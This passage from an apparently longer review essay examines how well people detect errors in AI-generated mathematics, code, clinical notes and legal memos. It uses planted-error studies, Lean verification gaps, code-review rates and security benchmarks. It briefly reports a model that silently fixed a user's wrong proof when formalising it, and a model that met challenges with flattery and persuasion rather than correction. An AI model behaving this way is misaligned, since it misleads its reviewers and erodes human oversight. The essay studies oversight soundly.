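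Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate the answers of several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. Fatigue or the change in scoring method between rounds could also have contributed to this.

### What more time or training would add

None of these experiments gave the same items to reviewers with different amounts of time, so they can't show how much an extra hour would help. Clinicians took about half an hour per question and caught 44% of wrong answers, while Park and colleagues' readers took a median of 6.8 minutes and caught 69% of contradictions, but the studies can't be compared to answer this question because their errors and readers were entirely different. Park and colleagues found that detection rates stayed about the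 same when they left out people who had answered quickly. This suggests that haste was not the main problem, although people who choose to work slowly may differ in other ways.

Evidence on expertise is a little better. When professionals and crowd workers judged the same texts in the translation study described earlier, the professionals saw a large gap between human and machine translations, while the crowd workers saw almost none. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, by contrast, further training made no visible difference among doctors. One doctor who had not yet finished the British licensing process matched the answer key 57% of the time, and the fully licensed doctors ranged from 51% to 59%. But the doctor without a full license answered only 35 questions, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

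The reasons that McAleese and colleagues give suggest that time and expertise help with different errors. More time helps a reviewer who could recognise the bug but has not reached it yet. It helps much less if the reviewer does not know how a particular code library behaves, unless they use the time to learn. Suppose the chance of missing a recognisable bug shrinks steadily with time, as in Lijo's model, and that finding one takes 30 minutes on average. A reviewer then catches 81% of such bugs in 50 minutes and 93% in 80. If the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise 40% of all the bugs, the overall detection rate is 49% after 50 minutes and 56% after 80, and it can never exceed 60%. Half an hour more therefore adds 7 points to the 50-minute rate, while supplying the missing knowledge would add 32.

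To measure these effects, researchers could give the same programs to novices and specialists, with time limits of perhaps 15 minutes, an hour and three hours. They would need to plant several kinds of bugs and report the results for each kind, because an average would hide which kinds reviewers find more often when they have more time. If the detection rate levelled off well below 100% for the novices but not for the specialists, paying novices for more hours would be a poor way to supervise the model.

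### What planted errors cannot show

People and prompted models choose what to plant, so planted errors are not a sample of the errors a model makes. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than the ones earlier raters had reported. As a result, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and one version could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on the reported bugs.

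Reported bugs have the opposite bias. Suppose a model makes 100 bugs, and raters catch half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, an average of 60%. The first rater will report about 45 of the easy bugs and 15 of the hard ones. A second rater with the same skill will catch 75% of these 60, which overstates the true detection rate by 15 points. In general, the overstatement is

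Var(d) / d̄

where d is again the chance that raters catch a given error and d̄ is its average. The true rate for the model's own bugs may lie somewhere between the rates for planted and for reported bugs, but nothing guarantees this.

Tests also contain far more errors than ordinary work with a good model. Half of the programs in *FindTheFlaws* were wrong, as were 72% of the medical answers in the main analysis. If people become less alert when errors are rare, these tests overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in practice. A company can reduce this overestimate by planting a few errors in reviewers' normal work, provided that this doesn't raise the overall error rate much.

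Planted errors also tend to be confined to one place. McAleese and colleagues used short, single-file programs, and they point out that a real bug can be spread over many lines and be hard to explain. Park and colleagues edited one step or detail at a time, but real explanations can contain several subtler problems at once. A program can also contain a real bug that nobody planted. If a reviewer reports that bug but overlooks the planted one, the test records a miss even though the reviewer did useful work.

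The main limitation of these tests for judging whether errors become subtler is that the people planting the errors decide how subtle they are. The tests can show that reviewers miss certain kinds of error, but not that newer models make those kinds more often. Planted errors could still help to test one possible cause, that the code around a bug makes it harder to see. Researchers could put the same bug into programs by an older and a newer model and compare how often reviewers miss it. If reviewers missed it more often in the newer model's code, the surrounding code would be the reason.

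## Expert checking of AI work in mathematics

Mathematicians can see which mistakes people miss without planting errors, because models make plenty of their own and specialists can usually settle whether a proof is right. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, claims that more mathematics papers now involve AI assistance and that the problems in these papers are "harder to spot on the surface". It gives this as a reason to build models that review papers. The cases below are better evidence because they include dates, counts and the names of some of the checkers.

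In 2023 and 2024, researchers studied errors in much easier mathematics that people could check with a calculator, such as the long additions in Zhou and colleagues' tests and the school problems in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. By July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Former medallists graded its proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The cases below, from October 2025 onwards, mostly involve research questions, which only specialists in the field can judge. Much of the extra work of checking therefore comes from the move to harder questions (task shift), and these cases can't show that errors became subtler on questions of the same difficulty.

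### Ten research problems with known answers

In early 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had unpublished proofs, which they kept encrypted while others attempted the questions. People had a week, and the organisers did not grade the results, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The organisers had also tried some AI systems themselves. Scientific American reported that the systems produced a confident proof for every problem, but only the proofs for the ninth and tenth were correct.

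OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave five of them a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other people analysed the proof. According to The Sociable, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had listed it among at least six solutions he believed correct "based on feedback from experts". Specialists had therefore apparently not caught the flaw when they first looked at the proof. OpenAI did not say what the flaw was.

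These were good conditions for finding errors, because the organisers already knew a correct proof of each result. Someone who has proved a theorem knows which step is difficult and can check it first, but a reviewer of a proof of an open problem has no earlier proof to guide them.

The organisers still found the work hard. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes Abouzaid on a typical reaction to the errors: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" When a human paper uses a field's vocabulary fluently, a referee can assume the author knows the basics and concentrate on the difficult steps. A model can write just as fluently and still get a basic step wrong, so the referee has to check those steps too. This makes errors more work to find, even when they are obvious to anyone who looks at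 them.

For the second batch of problems, which the organisers ran from March to June 2026, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to test automatic proof checkers. It started with 39 solutions by four AI systems. The researchers excluded one system, whose proofs each had many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, of which 3 were correct and 13 had a total of 24 errors. If the excluded system wrote about ten of the 39, the referees may have disagreed about ten or more of the others. Two referees can disagree even if neither missed anything, because they can find the same gap and differ on how serious it is.

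*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the four systems. Referees accepted its proofs for six of the nine problems in the analysis, with minor revisions at most, and rejected two. Johannes Schmitt, a member of its team, told Nature that the four systems seemed to be "missing one more critical and unexpected idea" on some of the problems that none of them solved. A proof that lacks one idea can still be right almost everywhere. If a proof has 200 steps and one is wrong, a referee who checks 100 steps at random has only an even chance of checking that step.

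### Solutions that were not new

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. The claim that the solutions were new was wrong. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing research he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

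People also mistook solved problems for unsolved ones after computers had checked the proofs. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another system rewrote them in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. But some of the problems already had solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of number 397, which had appeared in China's 2012 Olympiad selection test.

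*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports on a project that counted 13 Erdős problems as "addressed". Five seemed to be new solutions that the model had found autonomously, and for the other eight the team found earlier solutions in the literature. The five can't be confirmed as new, because no search can rule out an earlier solution. To catch a false claim of novelty, a reviewer needs to know the literature, including results stated in different terms.

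A success rate is also hard to calculate. The survey warns that a community list of AI results on Erdős problems is selective, mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and doesn't give the number of problems attempted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used a better design, with 68 open problems chosen in advance, a budget of $300 for each and formal verification of every solution. It also reports that experts have only begun to understand the solutions.

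### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them during an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could have problems.

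OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists changes including repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix to an outdated citation.

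A student could understand a sign error once somebody pointed to the line, but finding one requires following a research argument closely enough to notice that a plus should be a minus. Accounts differ on who found the one in OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI published the manuscripts before it had finished checking them. A company representative said that about half of the results had been published without full verification.

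The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they include only the problems people found in the first days, so this is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's November article, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 215 had none. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each of these, checking them all would take 4,300 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person, and no single person has the expertise to check work in so many fields.

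Specialists have looked at only some of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in number theory, his own area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Some readers gave up. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If the proof is wrong, his failure to find the error counts as a miss in the detection rate, although he never approved the proof.

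### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, along with any definitions it needs that Lean's libraries lack. A person or a model then writes the proof, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Reviewers must also make sure that the finished proof doesn't assume extra axioms or contain "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip a step. If the proof passes these checks, the formal statement is true, and nobody has to read the proof to know that. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the author claims to have proved.

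Machine-checked proofs can save reviewers a great deal of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reviewer who trusts the proof checker Lean can compare the formal statements with the claims in words and skip the proofs.

But a mistake in a theorem's statement can be hard to see. Suppose a slip in the assumptions restricts a theorem to even prime numbers greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so any conclusion about them has a valid proof, and Lean will accept that proof. Only a person who reads the assumptions and knows what the theorem was supposed to cover will notice the problem.

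A formal statement can also be meaningful but weaker than the announcement. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a highly critical blog post, objects that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the problem's official description excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. This objection would apply even if the proof were entirely correct.

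A committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page written proof private. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, says that the committee mainly checked in its published assessments that the Lean statements matched the claims in words. The post calls the assessments of two further results, which go beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, "highly incomplete".

### The Navier–Stokes proof

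OpenAI had claimed a solution to another Millennium problem on 8 September. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, in words and in Lean. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and the Lean version took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

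Mathematicians have taken much longer to understand the proof. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. In October, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed analysis and verification, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

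Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they do not match. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result than the written lemma. For another estimate, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times).

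Their paper also has a simple example of how a formal check can mislead a reviewer. A user gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have approved a wrong proof.

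A reader who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof after checking the statement. But using a lemma from the written paper still requires checking that lemma, unless a faithful Lean version of it exists.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how long a specialist would need to compare one paper with its Lean version.

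### Mistakes in the experts' own work

People who write formal statements make mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers checked the models' findings themselves and fixed the problems before releasing the dataset. They also report that the maintainers of FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, have accepted 511 corrections of this kind, about one for every seven statements.

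Answer keys have similar problems. The research institute Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with answers by expert mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though an error in a problem doesn't always mean the answer in the key is wrong.

Mistakes in an answer key distort measured detection rates more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and a model, independently, is wrong on 5. On average, the model will be right on 9.5 of the questions where the key is wrong, and these correct answers will be counted as errors. The model's real errors add another 5, or slightly fewer if the model and the key sometimes give the same wrong answer. About two thirds of the recorded errors are then correct answers. A rater who approves them will appear to have missed errors,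 so the detection rate will look too low. With a model that is wrong on 40 questions, only about 13% of the recorded errors would be correct answers. A study could therefore find that people detect a smaller share of the better model's errors only because the key is wrong.

### Errors that nobody has found yet

Like any record of checking, this one omits errors that nobody has found, and it over-represents those that people can find quickly. Critics needed at most six days to convince OpenAI that its proof of problem 2 was wrong, and the sign error was found within a day. But by the end of November 2026, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had been public for less than eight weeks, so specialists could not yet have found any error that takes a year to detect. Famous problems also attract more readers than obscure ones, so errors in manuscripts on obscure problems are more likely to go unnoticed.

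Companies can also screen out wrong proofs before publishing. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. If OpenAI rejected some wrong proofs, it probably removed mostly the obvious errors. The published errors would then be harder to find than the model's typical ones because of screening rather than training.

Researchers could estimate how many errors remain undetected by picking some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs at random and having two specialists referee each one separately. The overlap between the errors each specialist finds would give a rough estimate of how many both missed, though the estimate would be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. As OpenAI adds more Lean proofs to the collection, mathematicians could also see which of the results that referees approved turn out to be false. They would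 have to compare each Lean proof with the manuscript step by step, because a valid proof of the same theorem doesn't rule out an error in the written one.

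## Checking AI work in software, medicine and law

Software has the best records of how AI errors change over time. Researchers can run the programs that old and new models write for the same task, and a project's version history shows who reviewed each change and whether anyone later undid it. Medicine and law have much less complete records, partly because people often discover mistakes in clinical notes and legal memos late or not at all.

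### Code that works but is not secure

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 small tasks in five programming languages. Every task involved some security risk that the prompts did not mention. The researchers tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack aimed at one typical weakness.

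In every family, the newest models wrote more programs that passed both tests than the oldest did. Among OpenAI's largest models, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Google's, that share hardly changed, even though far more of the programs worked.

| Out of 100 programs | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
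|---|---|---|
| Do not work | 31 | 6 |
| Work but fail the attack | 31 | 28 |
| Pass both tests | 38 | 66 |
| Share of faulty programs that a test of function catches | 50% | 18% |

The last row follows from the other three. A developer who only checks that the code works would have caught half of the older model's faulty programs and fewer than a fifth of the newer one's. The share fell because most of the visible failures disappeared and most of the hidden ones remained, which is a composition effect in real data. The developer is still better off with the newer model, because about 44% of the older model's working programs were insecure, compared with 30% of the newer one's.

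Some flaws are new, however. When asked for a program that searches a text for whatever the user types in, earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's input as a regular expression, a search pattern that can include wildcards and repetitions. This is more useful, but it lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match. A developer who tried the program would see a better search feature and might not notice the flaw.

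The most persistent flaws are missing steps. Almost every model in every family wrote messages into a log file without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Nothing in such a program looks wrong. But a programming language's libraries can turn an omission into a visible failure. Among working programs that had to verify a signed login token, 73% of those in Go had a security flaw, typically because they did not specify which signing method was acceptable. In Python, 4% did, because the usual library will not read a token until the programmer names the method.

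### Bugs that a scanner can count

Static analysis tools look for known kinds of bug in code without running it. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) used one on solutions to 4,442 Java tasks, including some from two successive Anthropic models. They conclude that companies need such tools. All three work for Sonar, which sells the tool they used.

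| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, where tests existed | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Lines of code | 288,126 | 370,816 |
| Share of lines that are comments | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Share of bugs in the most serious class | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| Share of bugs involving concurrency | 1.4% | 9.8% |

The newer model produced slightly fewer bugs per line, but they were more serious on average. Bugs in the most serious class rose from about 25 to about 58, faster than the amount of code. But severity measures how much harm a bug can do, and a severe bug may be easy to see. Llama 3.2 90B, an older model that passed only 61% of the tests, also had 13.8% of its bugs in the most serious class, so the share doesn't simply rise with capability.

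The change in the type of bug is more relevant to detection. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, rose from about 5 to about 41. They may appear only under certain timing, so a program can pass the same test hundreds of times and then fail. Mistakes in the order or conditions under which code runs, which are often visible in the code, fell from just over 80 to just over 60.

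Sonar's later comparisons gave mixed results. *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* reports that 35% of GPT-5's security flaws were in the most serious class, a smaller share than for earlier models (nearly 60% for the Claude models), but that 20% of its bugs involved concurrency. In *New data on code quality*, Sarkar, who works in Sonar's marketing department, reports 198 of the most serious security flaws per million lines for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 wrote 974,379 lines for more than 4,000 Java tasks, while GPT-4o wrote about 210,000 for the 4,442 tasks in the earlier study. If the two sets of tasks were about the same size, a reviewer has to read over four times as much code for the same work, so checking can take more effort even when each line is safer.

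A scanner counts only the errors it has rules for, so it misses a cleanly written program that computes the wrong thing. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which a different scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and human inspectors found it in 74%. If bugs became subtle enough to escape Sonar's scanner, its figures would improve even though the bugs were still there.

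*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covers 126 studies, finds that low-level bugs become rarer in stronger models and logic bugs become more prominent, though it urges caution about comparisons between models. In one example of a logic bug, a program meant to count the changes needed to make a list alternate between two values always starts by counting one change for the first two items, even if they already differ. The program compiles and runs without error messages, but its answer is wrong.

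*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) compared patches (small changes that fix a reported problem) by older and newer models, and found that scanner results were similar when the models had fixed the same problems. Among all the patches that worked, one scanner's results differed significantly between the models. The difference disappeared once the comparison covered only problems that both had solved, so it came from the choice of problems. That narrower comparison leaves out the problems that only the newer model could solve, which is where task shift would hide subtle errors.

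The same paper found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed a median of three lines per patch, compared with six for Claude Sonnet 4. For DeepSeek's models, the median rose from four lines to six and a half. Shorter patches take less time to read, so checking Claude's patches for errors on these problems probably became less work.

Newer models may also write better tests, which help people find errors in the rest of the code. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found critical weaknesses in 10.3% of the sampled tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models wrote for one software project, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.6 and later models. Many of the critically weak tests didn't check what they were meant to check, or checked it too weakly, so a reviewer learns little about the code when they pass.

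But better models can also leave more out. *RoadmapBench* (2026) asked AI agents to build the features of a software project's next version. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 162 subtasks and its successor, Opus 4.7, failed 136. Errors in code the model had written fell from 94 to 75, but cases where it had not built the required feature rose from 26 to 40. The benchmark catches these omissions because it has a list of features to test. A person who reviews only the code, without checking it against the list, could miss all 40.

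### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source software projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the results. The patches were written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source projects with tests that decide automatically whether a patch works. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, but they knew that patches had passed an automated check.

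The maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had adopted. They rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which the tests had missed.

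METR found some sign that newer models are improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers, which would mean that tests catch a shrinking share of bad patches. The share of patches that passed the tests grew 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share that maintainers accepted, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the best models of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the trend was in the opposite direction.

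The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches don't show a steady rise in hidden errors either. Maintainers found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests passed them, and their only problem was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

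METR treats the maintainers' verdict as the standard, so the study can't show what they missed. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run on every change.

### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

A developer proposes a change as a *pull request*, other people or programs review it, and someone merges it into the shared code. If the change turns out badly, a developer can revert it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The engineers reached the target after ten months, and by then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

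| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with no human review rose from around 11% to about 32%. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

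Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Quality may have held up. AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, which doesn't suggest that reviewers approved them with little scrutiny.

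The same figures also fit a company that was noticing fewer of its errors. The share of changes that people revert is roughly

e × (1 − d) × s

where e is the share of changes that are faulty, d is the share of the faults that reviewers catch, and s is the share of the missed faults that someone later notices and undoes. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty. If reviewers catch 60% of the faults and people later revert half of the rest, they revert 2% of all changes. If reviewers catch only 20% and people later revert a quarter of the rest, the answer is again 2%, but the share of faulty changes that reach the product has doubled from 4% to 8%.

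The share s could easily fall when people read less code, because developers often find old bugs while reading code for other reasons. They may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold by the end of the study, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

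Growth in pull requests, about 9% a month at this company, also lowers the revert rate. If a fault takes three months to surface, each month's reverts come from a month with about 22% fewer pull requests, so a constant failure rate would look as if it had fallen by about a fifth. He and colleagues take the flat reverts as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such measures miss defects and incidents. To separate the two explanations, the company could have specialists re-review a random sample of merged changes from before and after.

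Review has not declined equally across open-source projects. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) may explain part of the conflict. It found that the typical project rarely skipped review, and those that did merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes.

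*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. Reviewers paying less attention to visibly AI-written code would not explain the decline in the other pull requests, which may come from a general shortage of reviewing time or from developers using AI without leaving a trace.

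### Clinical notes and medical advice

AI tools now draft clinical notes, which clinicians are supposed to correct. Axios describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which the AI drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A three-day cough and a three-month cough call for different decisions, but a note that lists only "cough" can look complete.

The first-year medical students in the study generally kept up the quality of their notes. They had written their own notes before they saw the AI's draft, so they had something independent to compare it with. A doctor who starts from the draft can check it only against memory, and a colleague who reads the finished note a month later cannot tell that a detail is missing. The students' result is therefore encouraging about writing one's own note first, but it provides little evidence about the more tempting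 practice of letting the AI write first.

In the medical studies described earlier, doctors missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Doctors in *FindTheFlaws* missed more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers to exam questions, although they spent about half an hour on each question.

In the clinic, reviewers will usually have less than half an hour, but they will know the patient, unlike the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, and can ask a question again if something looks odd. It is hard to guess which difference matters more. The low rates also don't show whether checking has become harder, because neither study had the same doctors judge an older and a newer model.

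### Citations in legal work

The best-known AI errors in law are invented cases, which a lawyer can catch by searching a database. Misread cases are harder to catch. The case exists and the citation is accurate, but the ruling is narrower than described, or the quoted sentence comes from a dissenting judge. To notice this, a reviewer has to read the case and know enough law to see the difference.

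Suppose an AI writes a legal memo that cites 20 cases, two of them invented and two misread. A lawyer can search for all 20 in perhaps 20 minutes and find both invented cases, for a detection rate of 50%. A newer tool that can cite only cases from a database will invent none, but it may still misread two. The detection rate of the same search then falls to zero, although the memo contains half as many errors and the lawyer still misses two. To find the misread cases, the lawyer would have to read all 20, which would take ten hours at half an hour each.

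Axios reports that developers have spent years grounding AI answers in documents, which has made the answers more accurate but not fully reliable. Grounding should remove invented legal cases first, because the tool can look up whether a case exists. It does less to stop the tool from misstating what a case says, and it can't guarantee that the search found the most important precedent.

The legal experts in *FindTheFlaws* flagged flawed sentences more often than they could explain the flaws. A practising lawyer has to know why a sentence is wrong before correcting it, so the rate at which the experts explained flaws may matter more in practice.

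Opposing lawyers gain from finding mistakes in court filings, a check that most other work lacks. Nobody has the same motive to read a private memo, and an error in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. Publicly known errors therefore come mostly from court filings, and invented cases are probably overrepresented among them because they are the easiest errors for an opponent to prove. A rise or fall in the number of such scandals doesn't show how many legal authorities lawyers have misread with the help of AI.

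### How the fields compare

| Work | Cheap independent check | When a mistake shows | Who can judge it | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof-checking software, once someone has written the proof formally | When a specialist reads the step closely | Very few people per topic | A wrong step, or a statement that doesn't mean what it should |
| Software: does it work? | Tests | Often at once, sometimes only under heavy use | Many programmers, but few who know a given code base | Wrong behaviour in cases that nobody tested |
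| Software: is it secure? | Attack tests for known weaknesses | When someone looks for the flaw or exploits it | Security specialists | A missing safeguard |
| Medicine | The patient's own account and test results, if someone consults them | Days to years later, and people may never trace it to the note | Clinicians with little time | A missing detail or a plausible wrong judgement |
| Law | A database search, for whether a case exists | When an opponent or judge reads the document | Lawyers in the specialty | A misread or missing authority |

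When a field has an easy way to check AI work, the errors that remain tend to be ones the check doesn't detect, whether developers use it in training or reviewers use it afterwards. Asking the model that made the mistake is a poor substitute for such a check. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques instead of a correction.

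Whether people check for mistakes depends partly on how soon the mistakes show. Axios also reports March 2026 research in which service workers failed to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A programmer whose change crashes the product hears about it the same day, but a doctor may never find out that a missing line in a note delayed a diagnosis, and so has little chance to learn which omissions to watch for.

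Scarce expertise matters most where easy checks are weakest. A company can hire more programmers to write tests, but it can't quickly hire people who know why a ten-year-old code base handles dates in an odd way. Omissions make expertise even more important, because a reviewer has to know what should be there. A security specialist may notice at once that a program never sanitizes its log messages, while a general programmer may read the same lines ten times without suspecting a problem.

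Of these fields, only software has evidence that errors are getting harder to detect from one generation of models to the next, and that evidence is mostly about automatic checks. Functional tests catch a smaller share of the faulty programs from Google's newest model than from its older one, and one of Anthropic's models wrote more timing-dependent bugs, which tests tend to miss, than its predecessor did. Both trends have exceptions. OpenAI's models left far fewer hidden security flaws than before, and METR's trend is too weak to rely on. Human reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied checked a smaller share of the changes, which makes them more likely to miss bugs even if they are as good as ever at finding them in the code they read.

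In mathematics, checking has become harder mostly because the questions are harder. The medical and legal studies cannot show a trend because each tested people on the output of a single generation of models.

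## Whether AI assistance keeps detection up

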